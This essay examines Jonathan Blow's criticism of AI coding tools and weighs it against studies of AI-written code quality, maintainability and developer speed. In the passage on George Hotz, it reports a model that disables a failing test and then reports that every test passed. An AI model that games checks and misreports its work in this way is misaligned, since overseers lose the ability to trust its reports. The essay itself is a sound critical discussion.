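# Jonathan Blow's argument that AI coding tools produce poor software and erode programming skill

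## Who Jonathan Blow is and how he judged software before AI coding tools

Jonathan Blow, born in 1971, is an American video game designer and programmer who has directed three puzzle games. Between games, he has spent much of his time building his own programming tools and criticising the ones other programmers use, in talks and on livestreams. He was already saying that programmers understood too little of what they were building on before large language models (LLMs) could write usable software, and his objections to AI coding tools came later. LLMs are programs trained on very large amounts of text and code that produce new text or code in response to a request.

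His first well-known game, *Braid* (2008), lets the player rewind time. It cost roughly $200,000 to make and made him a millionaire. Engadget's *'Braid' creator sacrifices his fortune to build his next game* (2015) reports that he spent all of the money on *The Witness* (2016), which is set on an island of line-drawing puzzles whose rules the player has to work out from the puzzles. *Order of the Sinking Star* followed in October 2026. In it, the rules of four small puzzle games by other designers interact across as many as 1,500 puzzles. According to Takahashi's *How Thekla created Order of the Sinking Star with 1,500 puzzles* (2026), a team of about ten at Thekla, Blow's studio, worked on it for more than ten years.

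### Building his own tools

Thekla wrote that game in its own programming language and on its own engine. A programming language needs a compiler, which translates code people can read into instructions a processor can carry out. The compiler also determines how long programmers wait between changing a line and seeing the result, and which mistakes they learn about before the program runs. A game engine is the software layer between a game's rules and the machine. It draws the picture, plays the sound, reads the controller and loads the files. Many studios license an existing engine, usually Unity or Unreal, and write only what is specific to their game.

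Blow's team wrote *The Witness* in C++, the long-established language for large games, and he came to dislike it enough to start on a replacement. Its working name is Jai, and he had a compiler to demonstrate by 2014. *Order of the Sinking Star* began as a small test of the new language (PCGamesN, *Ten years in the making, Jonathan Blow's new game*). He said he expected the game to be 10 or 20 hours long, but "it just blew up" (Engadget, *Ten years after The Witness, Jonathan Blow's next massive puzzle game*).

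In MonsterVine's *Order of the Sinking Star Interview*, Blow says that Jai made programming "a lot more fun", chiefly through "very fast iteration speed", meaning a short wait between an idea and a running test of it. His example of the benefit of his own engine is the map, where the player can pull the camera from behind a walking character up to a view of the whole world in one unbroken movement. He told Marvin in *对谈Jonathan Blow与Arc Games负责人* (2026), an interview for the Chinese games site 3DM, that a general-purpose engine would often stutter there. He compared such engines to heavy trucks, loaded with features his game never uses, and his own to a light sports car, which he said would be bad at hauling the enormous quantities of art in a big-budget game.

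These are Blow's judgements of his own tools, and they are hard to check because nobody has built the same game in Unity and few outsiders could try the Jai compiler, which was still in an invitation-only test in early 2026. He also told another 3DM writer, 泥头车, in *《沉星之序》制作人乔纳森·布洛访谈* (2026), that making a game in your own language is always faster, which seems hard to reconcile with a ten-year schedule. He concedes that the language took a long time, but blames the schedule mostly on a game that kept growing.

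Blow's standards are probably clearer from how he worked on the compiler than from the finished game. In Zuegel's *Jonathan Blow talks good design*, an interview from the pandemic years, he explained why he had held Jai back for seven years when most people would have released it after the first good demo. He said the first version of any part of it is the work of someone who doesn't yet understand the problem. By about the fifth version, the code is much simpler, and usually faster and more robust, because he has learned what he was doing. He also described "a sinking feeling" when he went back to code he had written a month earlier and couldn't follow it. Whoever inherits the language would have little chance of understanding code that he can't follow himself.

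For Blow, programmers come to understand a problem by writing the code, and code that runs but that nobody can follow isn't finished. Programmers call the second idea maintainability, which means how easily and safely people can understand and change a program later.

### The 2019 talk

Blow made the general case in May 2019 at DevGAMM, a games conference in Moscow. The full text is in Blow's *Transcript of Preventing the collapse of civilization* (2021). He began with the American space programme, which went from almost nothing to a Moon landing in about twelve years and later had to buy seats on Russian rockets. He argued that technology does not improve by itself and gets worse if left alone, because people pass on what they know imperfectly.

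His older examples are objects whose makers left no successors. The Lycurgus cup, a fourth-century Roman glass, looks green when light falls on it and red when light shines through it, because the glass contains gold and silver particles 50 to 70 nanometres across. The Byzantine navy had flamethrowers whose burning liquid could not be put out with water, and the recipe is lost. The Antikythera mechanism, found in a Greek shipwreck, is a calendar machine with a surprisingly large number of gears. Blow argues that nobody gets results this good by accident, so skilled people must have spent years on trial and adjustment to make each object. He concludes that their practice disappeared too.

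The modern example is better because it shows how knowledge can be lost without a war or fire, when experts leave and their replacements don't know which questions to ask. Bob Colwell, later Intel's chief microprocessor architect, was working at a startup called Multiflow and could not get other companies' chips to work reliably. He took a list of faults to Texas Instruments, where people agreed with it and added more. They explained that older engineers had designed the first generation of these parts, but the new designers were "straight out of school" and didn't know to ask what a change in packaging would do to electrical spikes inside the chip.

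Later in the same talk, Blow calls the progress of computer hardware one of the greatest accomplishments in human history, but he doesn't address how this fits with his example of the chip industry losing knowledge. If he is right about both, the industry lost some important knowledge, noticed, and recovered well, so this kind of loss can be temporary. The best reply on his behalf is that Colwell complained and a chip that doesn't work is hard to ignore, whereas people who use software have mostly stopped complaining.

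Blow then argues that software is already in a "soft decline", which is only an inconvenience for now but could become a hard decline. He expects the audience to object that software is obviously flourishing, and answers that "software has been free riding on hardware", meaning that programs seem better because the machines running them are so much faster. He allows one exception, machine learning, and cites AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. But he says the machine-learning part of a photo app is tiny compared with the code that loads the picture and responds to the user's finger, and that this other code is deteriorating.

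### Does the bug list show decline?

To show how low expectations for software had sunk, Blow took a screenshot each time a program malfunctioned, and within a couple of days he had plenty. The text editor Emacs reloaded a file too early and cut off half of it. Gmail squeezed his reply into a column three characters wide. Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, showed an error when he entered a line of text for it to save. A Counter-Strike broadcast with a hundred thousand viewers showed an extra player called "undefined" for the whole match. In his Moscow hotel room, switching the air conditioning on or off sometimes made the phone ring. Two hours before the talk, Photoshop failed to open a new document.

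The list is funny, and most people could write their own. It is fine as evidence that bugs are common, but Blow also uses it to support his claim that "it's getting worse over time", and a count made once cannot show a trend. He would need a similar list from 1999, and some allowance for how much more software a person now uses in a day. A hotel thermostat, for example, could not have had this bug when it was a dial on the wall. That may be a good argument against software thermostats, but it doesn't show that programmers are losing their skill.

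Two of his items compare software with the past, and they point in opposite directions. The Emacs feature "used to work fine" until somebody broke it, which is a small but real decline. The Gmail fault reminds him of the Microsoft Word formatting bugs that frustrated everyone in the 1990s and 2000s, so people put up with similar bugs then. Blow also admits that his own count surprised him. If he misjudged how many bugs he was meeting that week until he wrote them down, his memory of how many he met twenty years earlier, when he kept no list, is a weak baseline.

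His other measure is "five nines", a phrase sellers of computer systems once used for 99.999% availability. Five nines allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and three nines (99.9%) about nine hours. Blow's laptop had restarted itself twice in the week before the talk, which he estimates put it below three nines. That may be right, but sellers made that promise about systems that companies paid a lot to keep running, and a home computer of the 1990s would also have failed the test.

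Blow may well be right that software became less reliable between 1999 and 2019, but his talk doesn't include the measurement needed to know. The same measurement is missing whenever someone concludes from a collection of bugs, whatever their source, that software is getting worse.

### What people stop being able to do

The stronger half of Blow's talk is about lost capability, and it doesn't depend on his list of bugs. Programmers once wrote the processor's instructions by hand. They moved to assembly language, a thin notation for those instructions, then to languages like C, and then to languages like C# and JavaScript that hide the machine almost entirely. At each step they got more done with less effort, and Blow says he doesn't want to go back to assembly. But he complains that people count only the gain. Programmers who no longer work at the lower level lose the ability to, and may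 end up not knowing where their data sits in memory or even roughly how big it is.

For the trade as a whole, he sees no harm in many people making games by plugging short scripts into Unity, but if everybody does it, nobody learns to build an engine. Unity and Unreal grew up when many game companies wrote their own engines, and they hired from those companies. He asks who will maintain the engines everyone now depends on once that supply of people runs out. He compares this to the Late Bronze Age, when a small trained class did the reading and writing, and the skill disappeared after the states that supported it collapsed. He thinks knowledge of what happens inside a processor is fragile in the same way, because very few people have it today.

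Blow argues that complexity speeds up this loss of knowledge. When a system grows too big for one person to understand, each person knows a smaller share of it and has less to pass on. General understanding, such as how a processor's cache works, gives way to trivia, such as which box to tick in Unity to make a picture display properly until the next release. One of his examples is a Microsoft program of more than 7,000 lines that only reports where certain files are on a computer. Blow got his own version down to about 500 lines and thinks two should be enough. His remedy is to simplify, starting with the code a programmer is already working on.

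Blow's argument is weak where it moves from "fewer people" to "too few". A society needs enough programmers who understand processors, not a majority, and Blow doesn't estimate how many that is or how close we are to running short. He worries that there won't be enough, but says "I just don't know". Economists usually answer that scarce skills pay more, so people learn them. That works if people notice the shortage early and someone is still around to teach, but in Blow's Texas Instruments story nobody noticed the shortage until the chips were on sale.

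People can also still learn this material if they are determined enough. In *How I made a custom game engine for Satelital* (2026), Dorta describes doing web and mobile work for years, listening to every available Blow talk, then learning C++ and building an engine alone. The game came out in November 2026, seven years after Dorta decided to start. This is evidence that the knowledge is not already lost, though few people will commit seven years to it.

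Blow is less absolute than the title of the talk suggests. Asked in 2026 what young developers should do, he told Marvin that Unity or Unreal is the best choice for anyone who wants to try out an idea quickly. He said learning lower-level programming is worthwhile for people who mean to stay with one kind of game and keep running into an engine's limits. He said neither route is better, since the choice depends on the developer's goal.

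### The tools that came afterwards

All of this reasoning predates AI coding tools, so it shows the standard Blow applies to them but is not a verdict on them. GitHub, the code-hosting company, first previewed its Copilot in June 2021, two years after the Moscow talk. The closest Blow came to the subject in 2019 was a joke that if countries cut each other off from the internet, programmers could no longer copy and paste their code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site.

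AI coding tools differ in how much they leave to the programmer. Coding assistants, such as ChatGPT and the original Copilot, suggest or write code that a programmer accepts, changes or rejects. A coding agent also edits files, runs programs and tests, and corrects its own work over many steps, so the programmer may see only the result.

Vibe coding now commonly means building software by prompting an LLM without reading the code it writes. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a February 2025 post on X for a style in which you "forget that the code even exists". He described accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back in until they went away, and thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

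Blow argued in 2019 that knowledge is lost when the people who have it fail to pass it on. With vibe coding, there may be no such person, because a program can work, and people can come to depend on it, without anyone ever having understood it. Blow doesn't extend the argument this way in the talk, but someone who rewrites a compiler five times to understand it has an obvious reason to dislike vibe coding. Takahashi reports that Blow is no fan of AI, even where it might make it easier to move his game's code to a new platform.

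## What Blow says about AI-written code and the programmers who rely on it

People who bring up Blow in arguments about AI coding tools tend to credit him with saying that LLMs write bad code or code with hard-to-spot mistakes, that programmers who rely on the tools get weaker, and that vibe coding makes software worse. No dated post, talk or interview has turned up in which he makes any of these claims. He may well have made all three, since he posts on X and programs live on Twitch, and live video is rarely transcribed.

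Blow's published remarks on AI consist of one short reply on X, a comment about machine-made puzzles, and an opinion that a reporter paraphrased. They make it fairly clear that he dislikes AI, but he gives almost no reasons. Anyone reconstructing his argument has to work from what he says about programming in general and add a couple of steps.

### His reply to Sam Altman

In March 2026 the blog post *Grief and the AI Split* quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressing "so much gratitude to people who wrote extremely complex software character-by-character". Altman added that it was already difficult to remember how much effort this had taken. The post also includes Blow's response, in which he called it "such a completely different reality from where I live" that it was "difficult to say anything meaningful about it at all".

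Altman wrote about hand-written software in the past tense. Blow was still writing code by hand for a game that came out seven months later, so the plainest reading of his reply is that Altman's description didn't fit Blow's own work. Blow may also have meant that the tools don't work, or that Altman was exaggerating for commercial reasons, but he doesn't say either in the reply. He also doesn't name a tool or give an example of bad code.

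His reality might also differ because LLMs learn from existing code, and very little Jai code is public, since Blow kept the compiler in an invitation-only test. LLMs have seen enormous amounts of JavaScript and hardly any Jai, so they probably write worse Jai. Someone who works in Jai all day could get much poorer results than a web developer using the same tool, and both could report their experience honestly. It is unclear from Blow's reply whether he had tried any of the tools.

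*Grief and the AI Split* also quotes the programmer Les Orchard, who thinks AI has exposed a division that always existed between programmers who love the craft of writing code and those who mainly want the program to work. Until recently nobody could tell the two groups apart, because they did the same work every day.

Blow fits the first group less well than he first appears to. He told 泥头车 in August 2026 that he supports making game development more efficient because efficiency usually lowers the cost, and that this was why Thekla made its own language, Jai. So he has no general objection to saving labour. If he thinks LLMs are a bad way to save it, he needs a reason that doesn't also count against Jai.

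### The machine-written code he accepts

In November 2025 Blow spent an hour and 42 minutes discussing programming languages with Richard Feldman, who hosts the podcast Software Unscripted. Blow may have mentioned AI in passing, but it doesn't seem to have been a topic. Metacast's *Jonathan Blow on Programming Language Design* (2025) divides the conversation into 16 chapters, none about AI. Feldman does cover the subject with other guests. The podcast's episode list includes Steve Klabnik on the quality of public debate about AI and Mitchell Hashimoto on how LLMs have affected his love of coding.

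The longest chapter, at 17 minutes, is on compile-time execution, which means running part of a program while the compiler is still building the rest. Another is on metaprogramming, which means writing code that writes or changes other code. Jai supports both, so if a game needs a hundred nearly identical functions, one for each type of object, a programmer can write a short piece of Jai that produces them all.

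Blow therefore can't object to code just because no person typed it. The difference between Jai's generated code and an LLM's would have to be in the generator. A Jai programmer can read the code that generates the hundred functions, and the same input produces the same functions every time. If one function is wrong, the programmer can find the faulty rule and fix it, which also fixes the other ninety-nine. Someone who asks an LLM for the same function twice may get two different answers, with no short rule to look up that explains either one.

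This contrast is an inference from how Jai works rather than something Blow has said about LLMs, but it would let him favour automation and still reject AI coding tools. It applies less well to a programmer who has an LLM write the generator and then reads that code carefully.

### AI in his own game

The dislike of AI that Takahashi reported in October 2026 extended even to porting the game's code, where AI might help. Much of the work of porting, or getting a finished program to run on a different machine, is replacing one system's way of drawing pictures or reading a controller with another's. The team already understands the game and can compare the new version's behavior with the old one's, so this should be one of the least worrying uses of an LLM for a programmer concerned about code that nobody understands.

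AI help with porting would also have been useful to Thekla. Takahashi says the studio was in danger of running out of money a couple of years earlier, and MonsterVine reports that the game is coming to Nintendo's Switch 2. John Gruber, a technology writer quoted in *Grief and the AI Split*, suggests that good programmers who avoid AI either object to it on principle, have a project it doesn't suit, or haven't put in the time to learn it. If Blow granted that AI could help with a port, he is probably in the first group, at least in part, because a complaint about code quality would not explain turning down help that he expects to work. But the concession appears in Takahashi's paraphrase and could be Takahashi's rather than Blow's.

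Blow is not strict about AI in everything he releases. In June 2026 Kotaku reported that the game's demo opened by asking players whether they wanted to keep its computer-generated placeholder voices. The option to switch them off was labelled "No Clankers!", after a slang insult for robots and AI. Kotaku inferred from the disclosure on the demo's store page that the voices were probably AI. Switching them off left only a handful of conversations with subtitles alone, and the reviewer concluded that Blow had gone out of his way to use the generated voices. It seems at least as likely that actors had already recorded most of the lines and the team was filling the gaps.

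Blow does not reject every use of AI, since his studio uses AI-generated placeholder voices. These voices are very different from AI-written code, because nobody has to maintain them or build on them and the studio plans to discard them. Karpathy defended vibe coding for weekend projects on similar grounds.

### Why he designs puzzles by hand

Blow comes closest to giving a reason in an interview with PCGamesN from around December 2025. He was explaining why he didn't leave the puzzle levels to procedural generation, in which a program builds content from rules. "The procedural generator doesn't really know what those ideas are," he said, then added, "at least not with current technology."

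A program can easily make box-pushing puzzles. It places walls and boxes at random, searches for a sequence of moves that reaches the exit, and keeps the layouts that can be solved. That guarantees a solution but doesn't make the puzzle interesting. Blow told Marvin that each puzzle should have its own idea, clear enough that a player could explain it to someone else. One of his examples is using a magic mirror to teleport much farther than seems possible. Thekla cut between half and two-thirds of the puzzles it designed, and Blow told MonsterVine that the team revised some levels more than a dozen times.

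Blow told 泥头车 that players sometimes find a stupid solution that bypasses the idea behind a level, and they tend to take it because it's easier. His team then treats the level as broken, even though people can finish it, and either changes the layout or drops the level and tries the idea somewhere else.

Someone could make a similar complaint about AI-written code. A program might pass all its tests in a way that misses the purpose of the task, just as a player can reach the exit without using the mirror. This is probably the best way to define "subtly wrong" in Blow's terms, though he was talking about levels. The comparison is limited, because a puzzle without an idea has failed completely, whereas a payroll program only has to pay people the right amount. If the tests check that thoroughly, it doesn't matter much whether the code has an elegant idea behind it.

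Procedural generators are also much older and simpler than LLMs. They follow a designer's rules and can't describe what a level is for. An LLM can usually describe the purpose of code in a sentence, which is the test Blow sets for a puzzle. People disagree about whether that counts as knowing the idea, but his objection is harder to sustain against a tool that can often pass his test. Blow also limits his claim to "current technology", meaning the tools of 2025, so better ones could change his mind.

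### An argument from his other remarks

Blow's general remarks about programming do add up to an argument against AI coding tools if someone supplies the missing steps. It goes roughly like this:

- People come to understand a problem by writing the code for it, usually several times.
- Code that nobody understands isn't finished, because nobody can safely change it.
- People lose abilities they stop using, and then they can't teach them to anyone else.
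- **Added:** A programmer who gets the code from an LLM skips the work that would have produced the understanding.
- **Added:** Reading the code, testing it or asking the LLM to explain it doesn't make up for what the programmer skipped.

The unmarked steps are Blow's, from the 2019 talk and his account of writing the Jai compiler. If all five steps are true, the software gets worse and the programmers become less skilled for the same reason, that nobody did the work of understanding the code. The argument applies most clearly to vibe coding. It is weaker for a programmer who reviews an assistant's suggestions line by line, because that programmer has skipped much less of the work.

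Whether AI-written code can be good depends largely on why Blow's fifth version of something is better than his first. He credits what he learned along the way, but a coding agent can also write five versions, test each and keep the best. If most of the improvement comes from trying things and discarding the failures, the agent can achieve it too, and the code might be good even though no person understands it. If the improvement depends on someone gradually working out what the program should do, the person instructing the agent has to do that, and may find it hard without having written any of the code. Blow's experience doesn't show which explanation is right, because he did the trying and the learning together.

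Blow accepts earlier tools that took over some of programmers' work, such as compilers and, for some purposes, ready-made engines. To defend his claim that AI tools erode skill, he would need to explain why handing work to an LLM is worse than handing it to a compiler.

The best explanation is probably that compilers are more reliable than LLMs. People who write in C rarely check the compiler's output, because it is almost always right, so they lose little by being unable to read it. LLMs make mistakes more often, so their users need to be able to read code and find the faults, and they may be getting less practice at that. But checking code is itself a kind of practice, and if LLMs become as reliable as compilers, most programmers will need the skill less. That would still leave Blow's 2019 worry about who maintains the lower layers.

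Whether vibe coding makes software worse depends partly on what counts as worse. Gruber argues in *Grief and the AI Split* that people are using AI to make apps and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written, and that there might be ten times as much AI-generated code as human-written code. If that's right, the average program could get worse without any existing program changing. Someone may still be better off with a clumsy home-made app for tracking their medication than with no app. Blow would worry about the damage done when other people depend on that app, or when a programmer copies part of it into a larger program.

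Blow's older complaint about complexity applies most directly to AI coding, because tools that make code much easier to write encourage people to produce more of it, and somebody has to maintain whatever they keep. Programmers who want less code can also use LLMs to delete and simplify it, so more code isn't inevitable. AI can't be the original cause of the decline, though, because Blow said software was already declining in 2019.

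### Has he changed his mind?

Blow's dislike of AI coding tools doesn't seem to contradict his 2019 account of software's decline, which exempted machine learning. He could admire AlphaGo and still dislike coding tools, because AlphaGo did something nobody knew how to program by hand, while coding tools are meant to do work that he can do himself and says he enjoys.

He has also discussed AI as an investment, in a video titled *Jonathan Blow on the AI bubble and the dot-com boom*, which facts.dev lists in *Hackernews posts about Jonathan Blow*. Whether AI companies are overvalued is a separate question from whether their tools write good code. People kept using the web after the dot-com boom, for example, even though many internet companies had failed.

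## Whether AI coding tools make software worse

One reply to Blow is that he could be right about his own work but wrong about most software, because he isn't a typical programmer. A programmer who admires him points out that he works on unusually hard, low-level problems. Hardly any human programmer would meet his standard either. Companies earn a lot of money from terrible code that people wrote, and this programmer thinks LLMs already write better code than much of it, but still wouldn't ask one for a low-level game engine.

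Another reply is that experts can check what the tools produce and so build more than they could alone. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about LLMs, argues that the tools let programmers apply their expertise at a higher level, but only if they know enough to catch the mistakes.

Blow's side has a good answer to the point about profitable bad code. Most useful programs last for years and people keep changing them, and each change to tangled code takes longer and is more likely to break something. A company can make money from such a program while paying twice what it should for each new feature. Tangled code hardly matters if nobody will ever change the program.

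*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found that agents also benefited from cleaner code. The paper calls this a small piece of evidence against the idea that bad code might matter less with agents because they don't get tired of reading it. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefits add up over the life of a project.

### A rate limiter that seems to work

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, gave a good example of subtly wrong code in September 2025. He had asked an AI tool to build a rate limiter, which turns clients away when they send a service too many requests. In the passage Willison quotes, Ronacher says the rate limiter "worked" but was built on poor storage decisions and lacked jitter, a small random variation in how long each client waits before retrying.

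Suppose a service can accept 100 requests a second. It has just rejected 1,000 clients and told each one to retry in exactly one second. All 1,000 retry together, so the service accepts 100 and rejects 900. Those 900 retry together a second later, and the pattern repeats until every client has been accepted. This takes ten rounds and 5,500 requests (1,000 + 900 + ... + 100), of which the service rejects 4,500.

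With jitter, each client instead waits a random time of up to ten seconds. About 100 arrive each second, and the service accepts nearly all of them on the first attempt. Random arrivals bunch up a little, so a few dozen clients must retry, but the total is only slightly more than 1,000 requests.

Jitter cuts the worst second from 1,000 requests to roughly 100, though it doesn't clear the crowd of clients any sooner. Rejecting a client also takes some work, so a big enough crowd can slow the service until it accepts fewer than 100 a second, while new clients keep arriving. The Main Thread, a programming newsletter, describes this happening to a job that sent 5,000 documents to an LLM. The job retried every rejected request after exactly one second, and the waves of retries kept triggering more rejections.

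A programmer who tests the limiter with one client will see it reject a request and, after a wait, accept the next one, so nothing looks wrong until the service is busy. Ronacher says the fault is easy to fix for people who know rate limiters, but dangerous for anyone else.

Ronacher nevertheless favours the tools. He estimated that AI had written more than 90% of one infrastructure component at his new company. jsr6720 quotes him in *90/10 rule on AI code* as saying that some things that once took a day or two to figure out now take 10 to 15 minutes. He gets these results by paying close attention to the architecture and the database, and he won't give some jobs to AI. By February 2026 he was more worried, and wrote in *The Final Bottleneck* that more and more people were telling him they no longer knew what was in their own code.

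In 2026, George Hotz, another well-known programmer, made a criticism similar to the one people attribute to Blow and gave more reasons for it. According to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*, he spent six months testing models and tools and concluded that they make quick prototypes but fail on the fine details. He thinks the flaws are becoming "harder and harder to detect" because LLMs are getting better at imitating the look of good code. One of his examples is a model that disables a failing test and then reports that every test passed.

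Hotz may be right that a better tool's mistakes are harder to detect, but that doesn't mean more of them get through. If a tool makes ten mistakes and a reviewer misses one in ten, one gets through. If a better tool makes two and the reviewer misses half, one still gets through. Karpathy agrees with Hotz that the code is often bloated and brittle, but says people who use agents well can become far more than ten times as productive. They mostly disagree about whether such code is worth having.

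### How much faster programmers work

The best-known trial of AI coding tools measured speed, not quality, though people often cite it as evidence about both. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the trial in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with LLMs built in.

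Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The setting was probably hard for AI, because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and the developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show the tools are useless elsewhere. It also doesn't show that AI made the code worse, since changes from both conditions went through the projects' usual strict reviews. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed may be the more lasting finding, because it is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much AI helps, including Karpathy's and Blow's.

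METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. For the returning developers, the range runs from a 38% decrease in completion time to a 9% increase.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers running several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate. The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, so it's a poor guide to those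 of late 2026.

### What happens to a project's code

Researchers who study software quality have mostly compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, found 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor. The date each file was added shows roughly when the project started using Cursor. They matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones without the file and compared how the two groups changed over the same months, so that anything affecting all projects equally would cancel out.

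The Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the increase had disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and stayed high. Cognitive complexity, a score meant to measure how hard code is to understand, rose by about 42% and also stayed high. The amount of duplicated code didn't change significantly.

The warnings and the complexity score are both totals for a whole project, and He and colleagues attribute much of the increase in warnings to projects getting bigger. In a second model, which separates the effects of speed, size and quality on one another, Cursor has no effect of its own on warnings and raises complexity by 9%. The 9% is probably the better estimate of how much more complex the code itself was, but the larger figures still matter to Blow's complaint about complexity.

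The second model also supports the argument that poor code slows later work. Doubling a project's complexity cut the lines its programmers added afterwards by about 65%. But lines added is a crude measure of progress, because a programmer who shortened a bloated program, as Blow did with Microsoft's file finder, would score very badly on it.

The study has other limits. A settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much the team used it, and projects in both groups may have used other AI tools. Half of the Cursor projects had three or fewer contributors, which left many with few people to review code. The data also end in August 2025.

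*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied a similar design to coding agents and reported that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, while only projects new to AI tools got a large burst of speed. The damage may depend on how teams work. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), quality fell most in projects with the least developed practices for using AI, such as keeping written instructions for agents alongside the code. Careful teams are more likely to write such instructions, so their care may explain the difference rather than the instructions themselves.

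Warnings and complexity scores are only indirect measures of whether software fails. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

Bugs per developer would rise even if AI code were no worse, because each developer now produces more code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, puts the company's output per engineer at eight times its 2021–2025 level. Incidents per change are more worrying, because producing more changes shouldn't make each one more likely to cause an incident. Larger changes might cause more incidents, however, and Faros had no comparison group of similar teams without AI. The incident figures come closest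 to showing that software is failing more often in use, but they aren't conclusive.

### Whether the next change gets harder

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested maintainability, Blow's standard for finished code, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, either with or without an AI assistant. New developers then each extended a randomly assigned version without AI.

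In the first group, AI had cut the median completion time by 30.7%. The new developers took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether the code they inherited had been written with or without AI help. This is good evidence against the idea that code written with AI help is always harder for other people to change. But Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents became common, and it covered one application and one round of changes.

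More recent experiments test agents, but they also have an agent make the next change. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the working parts of some functions from existing projects and had an agent write replacements. They kept only the replacements that passed the original tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task on both the human version and the agent's version.

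Models succeeded less often on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. Standard complexity measures mostly didn't explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors, so a project can have a good complexity score and still contain the kind of fault Ronacher described.

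Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the later tasks twice, starting once from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. If everything from the earlier tasks also had to keep working, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

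Most of this loss came from earlier mistakes that the agents never repaired. In about two-thirds of cases, the agent's code was already failing hidden tests for an earlier task. When the code passed those tests, agents did about as well as they did on human code.

For example, Pan and colleagues asked an agent to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developer had fixed the incompatibility once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the places that its task exercised. The agent then failed a later task when it started from its own version, though it could solve that task when it started from the developer's.

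The two experiments gave different results on whether AI code that passes its tests is as good to build on as human code. Patel and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and included large professional projects. Pan and colleagues used newer models, and half of their projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines. The newer models may write better code, or the problem may appear only in bigger programs, where it would matter more to someone like Blow.

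Tests also miss many problems. METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The Decoder reported that many of these rejections were for basic functional errors rather than style. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. A programmer who reviews the code and sends it back for changes would therefore get better results, but a vibe coder might not notice the errors.

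Agent-written code that projects accept seems to last reasonably well. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from people and agents in 215 projects to see how soon somebody changed them. Lines from agents working under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, went unchanged for longer than human lines in almost every version of the analysis. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, they found no reliable difference. Programmers may leave code alone because it's good or because they're afraid to touch it, so these results don't show whether anyone understands it.

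### Rebuilt games and little-used languages

By late 2026, agents were succeeding at technically demanding work on games, which makes it hard to argue that LLMs can only handle simple websites. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that AI now easily does decompilation, working backwards from a finished game to source code that produces it, which was very slow by hand. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, adds that porting games has also become much easier.

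Decompilation is unusually easy to check, as TechSpot noted in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). An agent can automatically compare its version with the original game and keep trying until the two match. Someone designing a new game has no finished version to check against. Even when a decompiled program matches the original, its source code can be very hard for people to read. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* relays complaints about a wave of low-effort AI work.

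People still direct much of the work on new software. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The person may only have been deciding what to build, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the AI's code was bad. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that the lab's chief considered AI's help in building new models a major factor in its progress. Both reports fit Willison's view that the tools are most useful under expert supervision.

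Jai could still be harder for LLMs, because their training data contains so little of it. One game programmer tried something similar by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reimplement a feature in their own game, which they had written in the little-used language Odin. Claude Code searched the project, found the relevant camera code inside a larger function and wrote Odin well enough to impress them. The same programmer often got faulty Odin from ChatGPT, which confused the language with C.

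The agent probably did better because it could read the existing game's code and copy how it used the language. Thekla has more than ten years of Jai code, so an agent that can read it may have less trouble with the unfamiliar language than a chatbot that can't. But this test covered one feature in one game, and the programmer knew Odin well enough to judge the result. Odin is also publicly available, so LLM training data probably includes more of it than of Jai. No comparable test in Jai seems to be public.

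## Whether relying on AI makes programmers less skilled

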